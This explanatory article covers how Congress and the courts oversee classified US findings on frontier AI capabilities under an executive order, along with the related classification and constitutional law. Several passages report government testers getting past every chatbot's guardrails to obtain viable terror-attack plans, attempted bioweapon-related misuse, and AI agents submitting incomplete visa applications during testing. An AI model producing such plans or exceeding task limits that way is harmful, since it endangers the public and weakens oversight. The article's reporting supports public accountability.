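# Oversight of classified AI capability and threat findings by legislatures and courts

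## What classified AI findings are and how they become secret

Governments test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to learn what the models can do, and their intelligence services watch for people who try to steal or misuse them. Executive branch officials classify some of the conclusions, marking them secret because their release could damage national security. Legislators, judges and inspectors general (watchdogs inside government agencies) are responsible for checking these conclusions, which the public cannot read and which they themselves may struggle to obtain. They have done this for decades with intelligence on weapons, terrorism and surveillance. The main difference with AI is the role of the companies, which build the models being tested, sell them to the public and often know more about them than the government does.

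On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, a directive to US federal agencies that needed no vote in Congress. It ordered classified testing of AI models' cyber capabilities, meaning their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Six months later the government had not published the test, the score that brings a model under the scheme, or the terms on which companies take part.

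### Capability findings and threat findings

A capability finding is a government conclusion about what an AI model can do. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency that works for Congress, made one public in November 2026 after covert tests of four commercial chatbots the previous spring. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO staff tried two scenarios, building a bomb and doing economic damage, each on two models. Two models proposed an explosive device in a vehicle and two proposed a drone attack on the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours. Experts whom GAO consulted confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. The testers met resistance from all four products but got around the guardrails of each. The tests show that success was possible, but one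 run per model is too few to rank the models or to estimate how often a stranger would succeed.

A threat finding is a government conclusion about who is misusing, stealing or attacking AI systems, and how. Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, concluded that a foreign intelligence service had broken into an AI company and copied a model's weights, the numerical files that hold what the model has learned. That finding would be about the thief, and it would hold however capable the model was. The most sensitive part would probably be how the NSA knew, because an intelligence service that learns its messages are being intercepted changes how it communicates. GAO, which had no informant to protect, withheld its prompts and the attack "recipes" on safety grounds. It also did not disclose which model received which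 scenario.

Capability findings are usually easier to check than threat findings. A second team with access to the same model can rerun a capability test or run a better one. A threat finding usually depends on the reliability of its source, and an overseer can question that reliability but can seldom reproduce the finding.

Companies make both kinds of findings themselves. In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic found that a preview of its model Claude Mythos had identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Its announcement in September was closer to a threat finding. Anthropic said it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to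 biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Anthropic announced both findings itself and chose how much to disclose. Whether the government could have kept either finding secret depends on classification rules, particularly on who produced the information.

### How information becomes classified

The general US classification system rests on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The order appears to still be in force. EO 14409 uses the word "classified" without defining it and neither mentions nor amends the older order. When the government refused in October 2026 to release its AI testing papers, it based its argument on what disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to cause, a phrase that also appears in EO 13526. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review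 Framework* (2026) quotes the refusal letter. This evidence is indirect, and any president can replace the order by signing another.

Under EO 13526 an official can classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have original classification authority, which belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads whom the president designates, and subordinates to whom they delegate it. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. It must concern a subject on the order's list, which includes intelligence sources and methods, cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure. The official must also judge that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to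 identify or describe that damage.

Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. An official who significantly doubts which of two levels applies must choose the lower one, and an official who significantly doubts the need to classify the information at all must leave it unclassified.

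For AI, the condition about ownership and control matters most. A developer may discover, with its own staff and money, that its model can break into bank networks. The government does not own, control or produce that knowledge, so no official can classify it. If the NSA then runs its own tests on the same model and reaches the same conclusion, it has produced a finding that it can classify, even though the company's engineers have already seen the model do it. When a company sends its results to an agency, the agency controls its own copy and whatever its analysts add, but that control does not obviously extend to the company's files. Nuclear weapons data are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts them from the moment they exist. Congress has passed no equivalent for AI capabilities in general.

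Most secret documents get their markings without a new decision about whether their contents should be secret. A civil servant who summarises or repeats classified material must carry over its marking, usually with the help of a guide to what is secret in a given programme. Officials call this derivative classification. Suppose an analyst writes a memo reporting that a model fell just short of the secret threshold in a secret test. Anyone who reads the memo and can use the model can work out roughly where the threshold lies. The analyst would very likely mark the memo, and the author of a budget request that draws on it would mark the relevant paragraph too. The results of a secret test therefore tend to become secret as well, even when nobody has separately decided that they are dangerous.

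EO 13526 also forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. The order bars classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. The ban on motives is limited, because officials may classify an embarrassing finding if they can honestly say that its release would help an adversary. A finding that an agency had missed a dangerous capability might do both. Outsiders who suspect an improper motive will struggle to prove it, because most of the evidence, if there is any, will be in the classified file. The clause on competition could matter more in AI than it usually does, since a secret list of the firms that get early access to a powerful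 model has commercial value.

To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance, which is an official judgement that they are eligible for access to secrets up to a certain level, and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. They must also have a need-to-know, meaning that their duties require that particular information. An NSA analyst with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarine communications has no right to open the AI test results. Under the order's definition, someone within the executive branch determines whether a person has a need-to-know, which has large consequences for Congress and the courts.

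The official who classifies a finding must set a date or event that ends its secrecy. The default is ten years and the usual maximum is 25, after which records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified unless an agency obtains an exemption. Anyone may request an earlier review, and an agency may declassify early if it decides that the public interest outweighs the damage from disclosure. These periods suit a spy's identity better than an AI model's abilities, because by 2036 nobody will need a warning about what a 2026 model could do.

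Agencies also keep unclassified documents from the public, including drafts, legal advice, company secrets and internal papers they have not published. An official can release such a document without a declassification decision, and a member of Congress or a journalist needs no clearance to read it. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request US agency records and sue if refused, has separate exemptions for classified records and for several kinds of unclassified ones. Much of the argument over the American testing scheme depends on which papers are classified and which are unclassified but withheld.

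### What EO 14409 requires

Trump had backed away from an earlier version of the order in May. Tom's Hardware reported that the May draft would have given the government 90 days with each model, and that an early unsigned draft would have made the scheme mandatory. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the final text as published in the Federal Register, is five pages long, and all its provisions on testing are in section 3.

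Section 3 puts three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days, until 1 August, and had to consult the White House and the Commerce Department, acting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST, the civilian body that houses the government's public AI testing centre, is the most open of these agencies but has only a consulting role, while the NSA, an intelligence agency, has a deciding role.

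The first task was to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a standard set of problems on which testers score different models. This one covers only advanced cyber capabilities; section 3 does not mention biology, chemistry or a model's tendency to escape its developer's control. The agencies derive a threshold from the benchmark, and a model above it counts as a "covered frontier model". The order leaves "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, after consultation with the National Cyber Director (the president's chief adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, CISA and others. Grammatically, the phrase refers to the threshold. It may also include the decision on each model, since developers can ask the government whether a model meets the designation and the order names no other official to answer them. The agencies share their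 assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", so sharing is at their discretion.

A benchmark can keep its questions private without being classified, and outsiders can still learn what it measures and how models score. NIST's centre has since taken this approach with the company Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with ambiguous uses that the two unveiled in October 2026. Scale withholds the test data so that models cannot learn them in training, but it announced the subject, the number of questions and the headline results. Models generally reach about 50% accuracy, and the best reaches about 67%.

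The second task was to design, with developers, a voluntary framework for government access to models before release. A participating developer can ask whether its model counts as covered. It can then give the government access for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These are organisations, chosen jointly by the government and the developer, that get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. The 30 days come before the partners' access, although press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no minimum for the government's access and no interval between the partners' access and everyone else's. It does not specify what happens after a bad result.

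Access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The sentence does not specify who must follow these requirements. Since it concerns a company's unreleased product in government hands, they are probably meant to protect the company against leaks by officials. Whether they also require the company to keep its results confidential depends on the framework itself.

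Under a further clause, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for the development or release of AI models. The clause covers only that section, and the government has other tools. In July, *백악관, 사이버 보안 민관협력 허브 ‘골드이글’ 출범*, a report in the South Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun, described a temporary export-control directive that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, and pressure on OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. A company deciding whether to volunteer for tests would have had such measures in mind.

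The order does not require anyone to tell Congress or the public which models the NSA has tested, how many crossed the threshold or what the tests found, and it gives no role to an inspector general. Agencies must carry it out "consistent with applicable law", so any existing statutory duty to inform Congress still applies. Under its last section, the order creates no right that a person could enforce against the government in court.

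### The testing framework from August to December 2026

Going by the date on the framework document, 31 July, the agencies met their deadline. On Monday 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would come to discuss it the next day, but did not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The selection of partners had started at least five weeks before the framework was final. The government's list of withheld records, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, includes messages to AI companies about partners cleared for early access to a covered model, the oldest dated 25 June. That date fits the July report about GPT-5.6.

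In early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". CBS News, which reported the remark, added that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of reviews or even disclose that they took part. The advocacy group Protect Democracy had by then sued to obtain the framework, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

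GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws, is easy to confuse with the model tests because it falls under the same order. The White House announced it on 14 July under section 2(d), and the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with companies that volunteer. According to MeriTalk's *New ‘Gold Eagle’ Platform to Fight Cyber Vulnerabilities, White House Says*, it had already begun to take in vulnerabilities from across industries and rank them for repair, and the White House did not name the infrastructure companies that helped to develop it. The Korean report, which relays Bloomberg, says that developers submit their models for evaluation through the GOLD EAGLE platform. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) treats the clearinghouse and the model tests as separate tracks, and the order's text supports that reading, since it describes them as different tasks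 in different sections. However, the same three departments have a part in both, and the two programmes may overlap in practice. A list of the flaws that a model has found is a very direct record of its cyber capability, and GOLD EAGLE presumably collects such lists under the rules for information that companies share with the government.

The third body is a policy task force, the interagency "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October (his administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI). On 29 September he and six technology companies had signed a one-page voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists the task force's leaders: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission;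 Emil Michael, an under secretary of war; and Scott Kupor, the government's head of personnel. When he announced the task force, Trump promised outreach to groups including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The Force has 120 days to deliver its recommendations. Gold counts from the charter, which makes them due on 12 February 2027; counting from Trump's announcement would make them due on 1 February. It is unclear whether the public will see the result. MeriTalk (2026) says the recommendations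 go to the president.

The Force's most important project for secret findings is an incident-reporting system. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael is to build the system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Clayton gave the example of Anthropic's AI agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. MeriTalk reports that the Force is considering mandatory reporting, though it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Such a system would give companies' findings to a defence official on a task force chaired by the head of US intelligence. An incident report could then become the basis for a classified finding, even if the company stayed free to publish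 its own version.

On 5 November the Justice Department added its own unit to counter threats from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). On 3 December officials met the accord's signatories, and the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee's review by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. These are the companies' own controls, and nothing in the announced terms opens the government's tests to inspection.

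### Classified, unpublished and public

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Item | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Text of EO 14409 | Public | Federal Register |
| Cyber benchmark | Classified, by the terms of the order | Federal Register |
| Threshold for a covered frontier model | Classified | Constantin |
| Framework document, seven pages | Unpublished; unclassified according to an August report, but the government claimed the exemption for classified records in October | Constantin; Bot Mutiny |
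| Names of trusted partners, 28 records | Unpublished; the government claims classification and business confidentiality | Bot Mutiny |
| Draft order of 24 May, cited for the legal authority | Unpublished, with no claim of classification | Bot Mutiny |
| Results of individual tests | Unpublished; formal status not announced | CBS News |
| GOLD EAGLE's existence and lead agencies | Public | MeriTalk |

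Accounts differ on whether the framework document is classified. On 3 August Constantin reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but that the framework itself was not, although it was not public either. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director answered Protect Democracy's request on behalf of itself and three other defendants in the suit. It withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, and cited FOIA's Exemption 1 for the framework. That exemption protects only records that are properly classified under an executive order. The August description may have been loose, or the document may mix unclassified text with a few classified passages, although the government maintains that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. Or an official may have classified the document after the request arrived on 7 August, which EO 13526 permits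 if a senior official takes personal charge of the decision, document by document. The public record does not show which of these happened.

The letter's wording also leaves the classification level unclear. According to the letter as quoted in Bot Mutiny, disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That phrase doesn't exactly match either level in EO 13526, which uses "serious" damage for Secret and "exceptionally grave" damage for Top Secret.

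The government invoked other grounds for secrecy besides classification. For the framework, it also cited a 2015 statute on sharing cybersecurity information and the exemption for internal deliberation and legal advice. Those grounds would remain even if an official declassified the framework. For the partner lists, it cited commercial confidentiality. For the May draft, which the government says covers the legal authority for the whole scheme, it cited only internal privilege, without claiming that the draft is a national security secret.

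Some material came out before October. On 15 September, the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) that the government had answered the lawsuit with 132 pages of records. He qualified the headline with the words "very partly". Bot Mutiny's account of the October letter does not mention those pages, and it is unclear how the two sets relate. The October list revealed the framework's title ("Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"), its date and length, and that the government had treated at least one model as covered.

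Public reporting up to early December shows no release of the framework's text, the benchmark, the threshold or any test result since that letter. The closest thing to a published finding came from the meeting on 3 December. The White House said that officials and companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies bearing on cryptography (the mathematics that protects banking, messaging and state secrets) "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The reported statement did not include the evidence or name the agency that made the assessment. The wording does not rule out a slower or narrower threat, and a reader without access to the assessment cannot tell whether that was intended.

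## The constitutional dispute over who controls secret information

EO 14409 does not require the president to tell Congress what the NSA finds, but Congress could pass a law that does. The courts have long avoided deciding whether a president would have to obey such a law. The Constitution does not mention classified information. It makes the president Commander in Chief, and it gives Congress the powers to declare war, raise armies and spend money. The president and Congress have each cited their own powers to claim a right to national security secrets.

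### The executive's argument

Justice Department lawyers have made much the same argument under presidents of both parties since at least 1989. It goes like this:

1. The Constitution makes the president Commander in Chief and head of the executive branch, and puts him in charge of dealings with foreign countries.
2. He cannot do those jobs without secrets, and keeping a secret means deciding who may see it.
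3. His power to make that decision therefore comes from the Constitution and does not depend on a statute.
4. Congress cannot use a statute to take away a power that the Constitution gives the president, or to stop him from using it effectively.
5. A disclosure to Congress is still a disclosure, so it needs the same permission as any other.

It follows that only the president, or an official who answers to him, can decide whether a member of Congress sees a classified finding. A law that takes that decision away from him is unconstitutional.

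The main judicial support for this argument is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base in Washington State that serviced Trident nuclear submarines. He lost his job after the Navy refused him a security clearance because of his history of drinking and his criminal convictions, some of which he had not disclosed. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears complaints from dismissed federal employees, but the Supreme Court held that the Board had no authority to review the Navy's reasons for refusing the clearance. Justice Blackmun wrote for the majority that the president's authority to classify information and control access to it comes primarily from his role as Commander in Chief and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant".

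The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law from within the Justice Department, applied this reasoning to Congress. Richard Nuccio, a State Department official, had disclosed classified information to a member of Congress, and a panel was considering whether he should keep his access to especially restricted intelligence. In *Access to Classified Information* (1996), the office told the panel that the president must have "ultimate and unimpeded authority" over national security information in the executive branch, with no exception for Congress. Members of Congress do not need clearances, because the executive presumes that elected officials are trustworthy, but they must have a need to know the information, which each agency determines through its own channels. On this view, a senator can ask for the NSA's report on a particular model, but the agency may refuse.

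Two years later the Department of Justice set out the historical evidence in *Whistleblower Protections for Classified Disclosures* (1998), a statement to the House intelligence committee. John Jay, defending the draft Constitution in the Federalist Papers, wrote that some informants would trust the president to keep a secret but not the Senate, "and still less" a large popular assembly. In 1792 the House asked George Washington for papers about a failed military expedition, and his cabinet advised him to refuse any whose disclosure would injure the public. In 1794 he withheld parts of some diplomatic correspondence from the Senate. James Madison, then a member of the House, conceded in 1796 that a president could sometimes withhold information even when Congress had a legitimate reason to ask for it.

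These episodes are good evidence that the first president claimed some discretion and that his contemporaries accepted it. They are weaker evidence about statutes, because in each case one chamber had asked for papers and Congress had not passed a law requiring the president to produce them. Washington also handed over the 1792 papers after the House narrowed its request to papers "of a public nature". *History of Refusals by Executive Branch Officials*, compiled by government lawyers, describes later refusals as infrequent, though not unprecedented.

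The 1998 statement is more moderate than the 1996 opinion. A Senate bill would have let any employee with classified evidence of misconduct take it to Congress on their own judgement. A House bill would have sent such complaints through an inspector general and the head of the agency, who could block one "in the exceptional case" but had to give the intelligence committees a reason. The Department of Justice considered the Senate bill unconstitutional and the House bill constitutional. It conceded that Congress has some authority over classified information, and it declined to define the exact limits of the president's authority. *Congressional Access to National Security* (Law Library of Congress, 2009) reports that a Justice Department official drew on the same statement in 2009 when he told Congress that the executive must be able to control national security information "where necessary".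 A law requiring reports on AI models would probably be constitutional under the 1998 argument if it let the president withhold a report in exceptional circumstances, but even then it might be unconstitutional under the 1996 argument.

### Congress's argument

Congress also bases its claim on the text of the Constitution, which gives it the power to declare war, fund the armed forces and write the rules that govern them, and requires the Senate's consent to treaties. Congress has the power to investigate because it cannot legislate sensibly without the relevant facts. The NSA tests AI models with staff and computers that Congress pays for, and the results bear on whether Congress should regulate the companies that sell the models. Congress can therefore argue that it needs the results for its own work.

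Congress can also point to decades of legislation. *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts*, a report from about 2014 by Congress's own research staff at the Congressional Research Service, describes control of classified information as a shared power. Congress has passed laws on classified evidence in court, foreign intelligence surveillance, public access to records, and mandatory reports to the intelligence committees. Judges have relied on some of these statutes to order the executive to disclose information. The report adds that no court had held that a statute regulating classified information improperly intruded on the president's power as Commander in Chief.

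The clearest clash came in 1974, when Congress passed amendments to FOIA that let judges decide whether an agency had properly classified a record. President Ford vetoed the amendments, and Congress overrode him. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, treats the override as evidence that Congress did not accept that the president alone controls classified information.

Some of the record favours the executive. In 1960 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee failed to get information about the loss of a U-2 spy plane. It criticised the administration for withholding the information but acknowledged that the administration had a legal right to do so. Several reporting laws also make exceptions for especially sensitive secrets. Executive lawyers say that Congress recognised a presidential power by making these exceptions. Congress can reply that it wrote the exceptions and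 could repeal them.

Both sides rely on the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. A power that exists without a statute may still have to yield to one, and Justice Blackmun wrote for the majority that courts have been reluctant to intrude on the executive in military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". He also examined whether the employment statutes gave the Merit Systems Protection Board authority to review security clearance decisions. This suggests that Congress could grant that authority, although judges sometimes rely on a statute to avoid a constitutional question. The dissent quoted a 1959 ruling about what "the President or Congress, within their respective constitutional powers" had decided on security clearances, which also implies that both have a role.

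However, Blackmun's qualification concerns when judges will step in, so it does not settle which secrets Congress can order the president to hand over to it. Nobody in Egan's case had asked for a document. The passage on the Commander in Chief is also a weak precedent on this question, because the Court was deciding what a personnel board could review.

### A refused report

Most lawyers analyze a conflict between a president and a statute using Justice Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Jackson wrote that a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the same subject. He distinguished three situations, which the table applies to AI findings.

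| What Congress has done | The president's power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the president's action | At its maximum | A statute lets him delay a report on a model for 60 days, and he delays it |
| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | In a "zone of twilight", where events may matter more than legal theory | No statute covers the finding, and he keeps it from Congress |
| Forbidden it, expressly or by implication | At its "lowest ebb" | A statute requires the report, and he refuses to send it |

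Suppose Congress enacts a law giving the president 14 days to send the intelligence committees every finding that a model passes the classified threshold. The NSA tests a new American model and concludes that it passes. The president refuses to send the report, explaining that the benchmark includes software flaws the NSA uses to break into foreign networks and that a leak would end that access.

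The refusal contradicts an express statute, so in Jackson's terms the president can rely only on his own constitutional powers "minus any constitutional powers of Congress over the matter". To win, he has to show that Congress had no power to pass this law or to apply it to this report. Jackson thought judges should examine such a claim cautiously, because accepting it would bar Congress from acting on the subject at all.

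Congress has considerable power here because it can regulate the sale of AI models and decides what the NSA may spend. Jackson also gave presidents the widest latitude when they use military force "against the outside world" and much less when they use their command power on the domestic economy. A finding that an American company's product can break into bank networks is mostly a domestic matter. A threat finding, such as one about how a foreign intelligence service stole the model's weights, mostly concerns foreign activity, so the president would have a better chance of keeping it secret.

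The software flaws make the case harder because they belong to an intelligence operation abroad. A judge could address this by dividing the report. The model's name, the date and the conclusion that it passed reveal almost nothing about the flaws, but the test problems would reveal them completely. On Jackson's reasoning, the president would probably lose a dispute over the conclusion but might well win one over the test problems.

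He would also object that a law covering "every" finding leaves no room for circumstances nobody foresaw, as the Justice Department said of the Senate bill in 1998. Congress could answer by allowing a delay, or a smaller audience, in exceptional cases. The law would then be more likely to survive a court challenge, but it would also be easier to avoid. A president who invoked the exception would be acting with Congress's permission, so his power would be at its maximum, and the committees would have to argue about whether the case was exceptional.

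Courts sometimes side with a president who acts against a statute, even though his power is then at its "lowest ebb". In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court let the president disregard a statute about passports because it held that he alone has the power to recognise foreign states and governments. To uphold the refusal in full, a court would have to find that he has similarly exclusive power over classified information, and *Egan* does not go that far.

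### *United States v. AT&T*

The courts came closest to deciding between the two branches in a dispute about wiretaps. In 1976 a House subcommittee chaired by John Moss was investigating warrantless wiretaps that the government had placed on national security grounds. The FBI had used telephone lines leased from AT&T and had sent the company a separate letter identifying each line. On 22 June the subcommittee subpoenaed the letters from AT&T, which was ready to comply.

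According to *United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (Leventhal, 1976), the White House offered to replace the letters with edited versions of the memoranda that explained each wiretap, describing the target only in general terms, such as "Middle Eastern diplomat". The subcommittee would probably have learned more from these than from the letters, which contained little beyond telephone numbers and addresses. The two sides agreed to start with wiretaps from 1972 and 1975, but could not agree on how the subcommittee would check that the descriptions were honest. The subcommittee wanted three cleared staff members, two of them formerly of the FBI or CIA, to compare a sample with the originals and take notes. The White House objected that under House rules any member could read the notes. President Ford proposed that the Attorney General do the checking, with a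 final appeal to Ford himself, and Moss refused.

Ford told AT&T not to comply, and the Justice Department sued to stop the company from complying. A district judge granted an injunction on 30 July, deferring to the president's view of the risk. In its *Notice to the Press* (1976), the White House welcomed the decision as recognition of the president's right "to determine when there are unacceptable risks" in giving such information to Congress.

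That reading did not last. In December 1976 the federal appeals court in Washington, with Judge Leventhal writing, declined to decide the case and told the two sides to negotiate. They narrowed their differences but did not settle, and the case came back. Leventhal (1977) rejected both sides' absolute claims. The executive claimed complete discretion over national security, but he wrote that this "does not stand up" because the Constitution also gives Congress powers over national security. The subcommittee claimed that its subpoena was beyond judicial review under the Speech or Debate Clause, which protects members of Congress from having to answer in court for their legislative work.

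He prescribed a procedure instead of choosing a winner. Subcommittee staff would pick ten unedited memoranda at random from the two years and compare them with the edited versions. The subcommittee had wanted to check a quarter of the 217 memoranda about foreign intelligence. The executive could replace an extraordinarily sensitive memorandum with another, but only after satisfying the district judge in private that the edited version was accurate and fair. If the comparison exposed cheating, the court would reconsider what Congress needed. The injunction would stay in place, and AT&T would keep the letters, unless the procedure was tried and failed.

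Leventhal did not decide which branch prevails if the procedure breaks down, how serious a risk of leaks must be to outweigh Congress's need for the information, or whether a statute would count for more than a subpoena. He believed the framers had deliberately left the division of power unclear, expecting the branches to compromise. The Department of Justice used that idea in 1998, quoting his opinion to argue that the branches should settle each dispute on its facts rather than have Congress fix the answer in advance by statute.

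The method could work for AI findings. Committee staff could compare the government's 3 December public statement about cryptography with the classified assessment behind it. But random sampling suits a large file of similar documents. If the NSA has found only a few models above the threshold, the staff would need to see every report.

The case reached a judge only because a company held the documents. Leventhal noted that the Justice Department could have refused to comply if it alone had held the letters. AI developers are in a position like AT&T's because they run their own tests and keep the results, so a committee could subpoena them. A president who sued to block the subpoena would start with a weaker claim than Ford's, because developers produce their own test results, whereas the FBI had written the letters in AT&T's files.

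### The arguments about unchecked control

Kitrosser (2007), in *Secrecy and Separated Powers*, makes the most thorough case for Congress. She argues that the Constitution contains no executive privilege (a president's right to withhold information) that can defeat a demand authorised by statute. In her view, courts should enforce any such demand, though they could still hear other objections, such as that the demand violates individual rights or exceeds Congress's legislative powers.

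Kitrosser concedes that the Constitution's lists of powers do not settle the question. Control of information could plausibly belong to Congress, which can pass laws needed to carry out the government's powers, or to the president, who executes the laws. A court might therefore weigh one branch's needs against the other's, as Leventhal did. Kitrosser thinks this overlooks why information is special, since people cannot object to a use of power they do not know about. In a distinction she borrows from political theory, a secret is shallow if outsiders know that it exists but not what it contains, and deep if they do not know that it exists. She argues that the Constitution permits government secrets only if they are shallow and the political process can undo them.

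The classified threshold under EO 14409 is a shallow secret because anyone can read in the Federal Register that it exists, and Congress can demand to see it. A test that neither the government nor the developer has disclosed is a deep secret because nobody outside knows to ask about it. Kitrosser's example is President Nixon's recordings of his conversations. Senate investigators learned that the tapes existed only because they could question a former aide, and the fight over their contents could not begin until then.

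She trusts statutes because Congress debates them in public and the president can veto them. The veto is a weaker reason than it first appears, because the president who receives a demand may not be the one who signed the law, and neither may have foreseen the secret in question. A law passed in 2027 about cyber capabilities could apply in 2035 to a finding that its drafters never imagined.

Shaub, in *The Executive's Privilege*, takes a position between hers and the executive's. He accepts that a president may sometimes withhold information from Congress, but only after finding that disclosing that specific information would cause concrete, identifiable harm, not merely because a document belongs to a sensitive category. Under this rule, the president in the worked case could withhold the software flaws, because he can explain the harm a leak would cause, but not the whole report just because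 the benchmark is classified.

The best defence of presidential control is practical. A president may have to act on a threat within hours, and Congress, with 535 members, cannot weigh the risks of disclosure that quickly. Somebody also has to be responsible for the decision. In the 1971 case about the Pentagon Papers, a leaked history of the Vietnam War, Justice Stewart wrote that "the responsibility must be where the power is". If every cleared employee could decide what to tell Congress, no one could judge what all the disclosures together had revealed.

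Leaks are the most serious concern. Every additional reader adds some risk, and an informant who merely believes that Congress leaks may stop talking. In the AT&T case, the government also argued that a full list of its wiretaps would have shown foreign governments which of their agents it was watching and, by omission, which ones it had missed. A full list of threat findings about AI companies would carry the same risk, because a foreign service that obtained it could learn which of its thefts nobody had noticed.

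These points justify different amounts of control. The need for speed justifies telling Congress late, but it is hard to see how it justifies never telling Congress. The need for a single responsible person is a strong objection to letting each employee decide what to disclose, but a weak objection to a law that requires the president himself to report. The danger of leaks can justify limiting a report to a few people and leaving out sources, and it may justify more for some threat findings. This argument is weakest for a finding that only describes what a publicly sold model can do, because a foreign government can buy access and test it.

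### What no court has settled

The executive's broadest claim was once tested directly in court. In 1987 Congress barred agencies from spending money to enforce secrecy agreements that obstructed employees' communication with members of Congress. A district judge held the provision unconstitutional in 1988 because it restricted the president's power too much. The Supreme Court vacated that judgment the next year because part of the dispute had lapsed, and told the district court not to rule on the two branches' relative authority unless it found it "imperative to do so". In 1990 the judge dismissed the case based on the wording of the law. The Congressional Research Service states that no court has struck down such a statute, but this is true only of rulings that still stand.

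Congress kept passing versions of the provision every year, but the Office of Legal Counsel still interpreted them as giving employees no right to disclose anything. Both positions have persisted because no court has decided which is correct.

The questions that matter most for AI findings are open for the same reason. No court has decided whether Congress can compel a president to give a committee a particular classified finding, or whether a law doing so would need an exception for emergencies. Nor has a court decided whether Congress can authorise an NSA analyst to take a finding to a committee without permission. Meanwhile, the executive has the documents, so a committee that wants the NSA's test results usually has to bargain for them.

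## How Congress gets access to classified findings

Congress has tried to spare its committees some of this bargaining through the National Security Act of 1947, as later amended, which requires intelligence agencies to report to Congress without waiting for a request (50 U.S.C. 3091 to 3093). These sections give rights only to the House and Senate intelligence committees, which have about 40 of the 535 members of Congress. Other members depend on party leaders, colleagues, or the executive's willingness to brief them.

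### The duty to inform the intelligence committees

Section 3091 makes the president responsible for keeping the two committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant ones that have not started. The committees can object to a planned activity, but it can go ahead without their approval. Section 3092 places a similar duty on the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of all agencies involved in intelligence. They must volunteer information, including about significant intelligence failures, and hand over material on intelligence activities that either committee requests for its work.

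An agency usually sends a written notice to the committee's secure offices, where staff with clearances read it and brief the members. The chair may then call the agency's analysts to a closed hearing. Members and staff can take notes, but classified notes stay in the secure offices. Members may discuss the matter with each other and with cleared committee staff. A House member who is not on the committee can ask to read its classified papers, and the committee decides whether to agree. The Senate committee can share information with another senator, who may then repeat it only in a closed session of the Senate.

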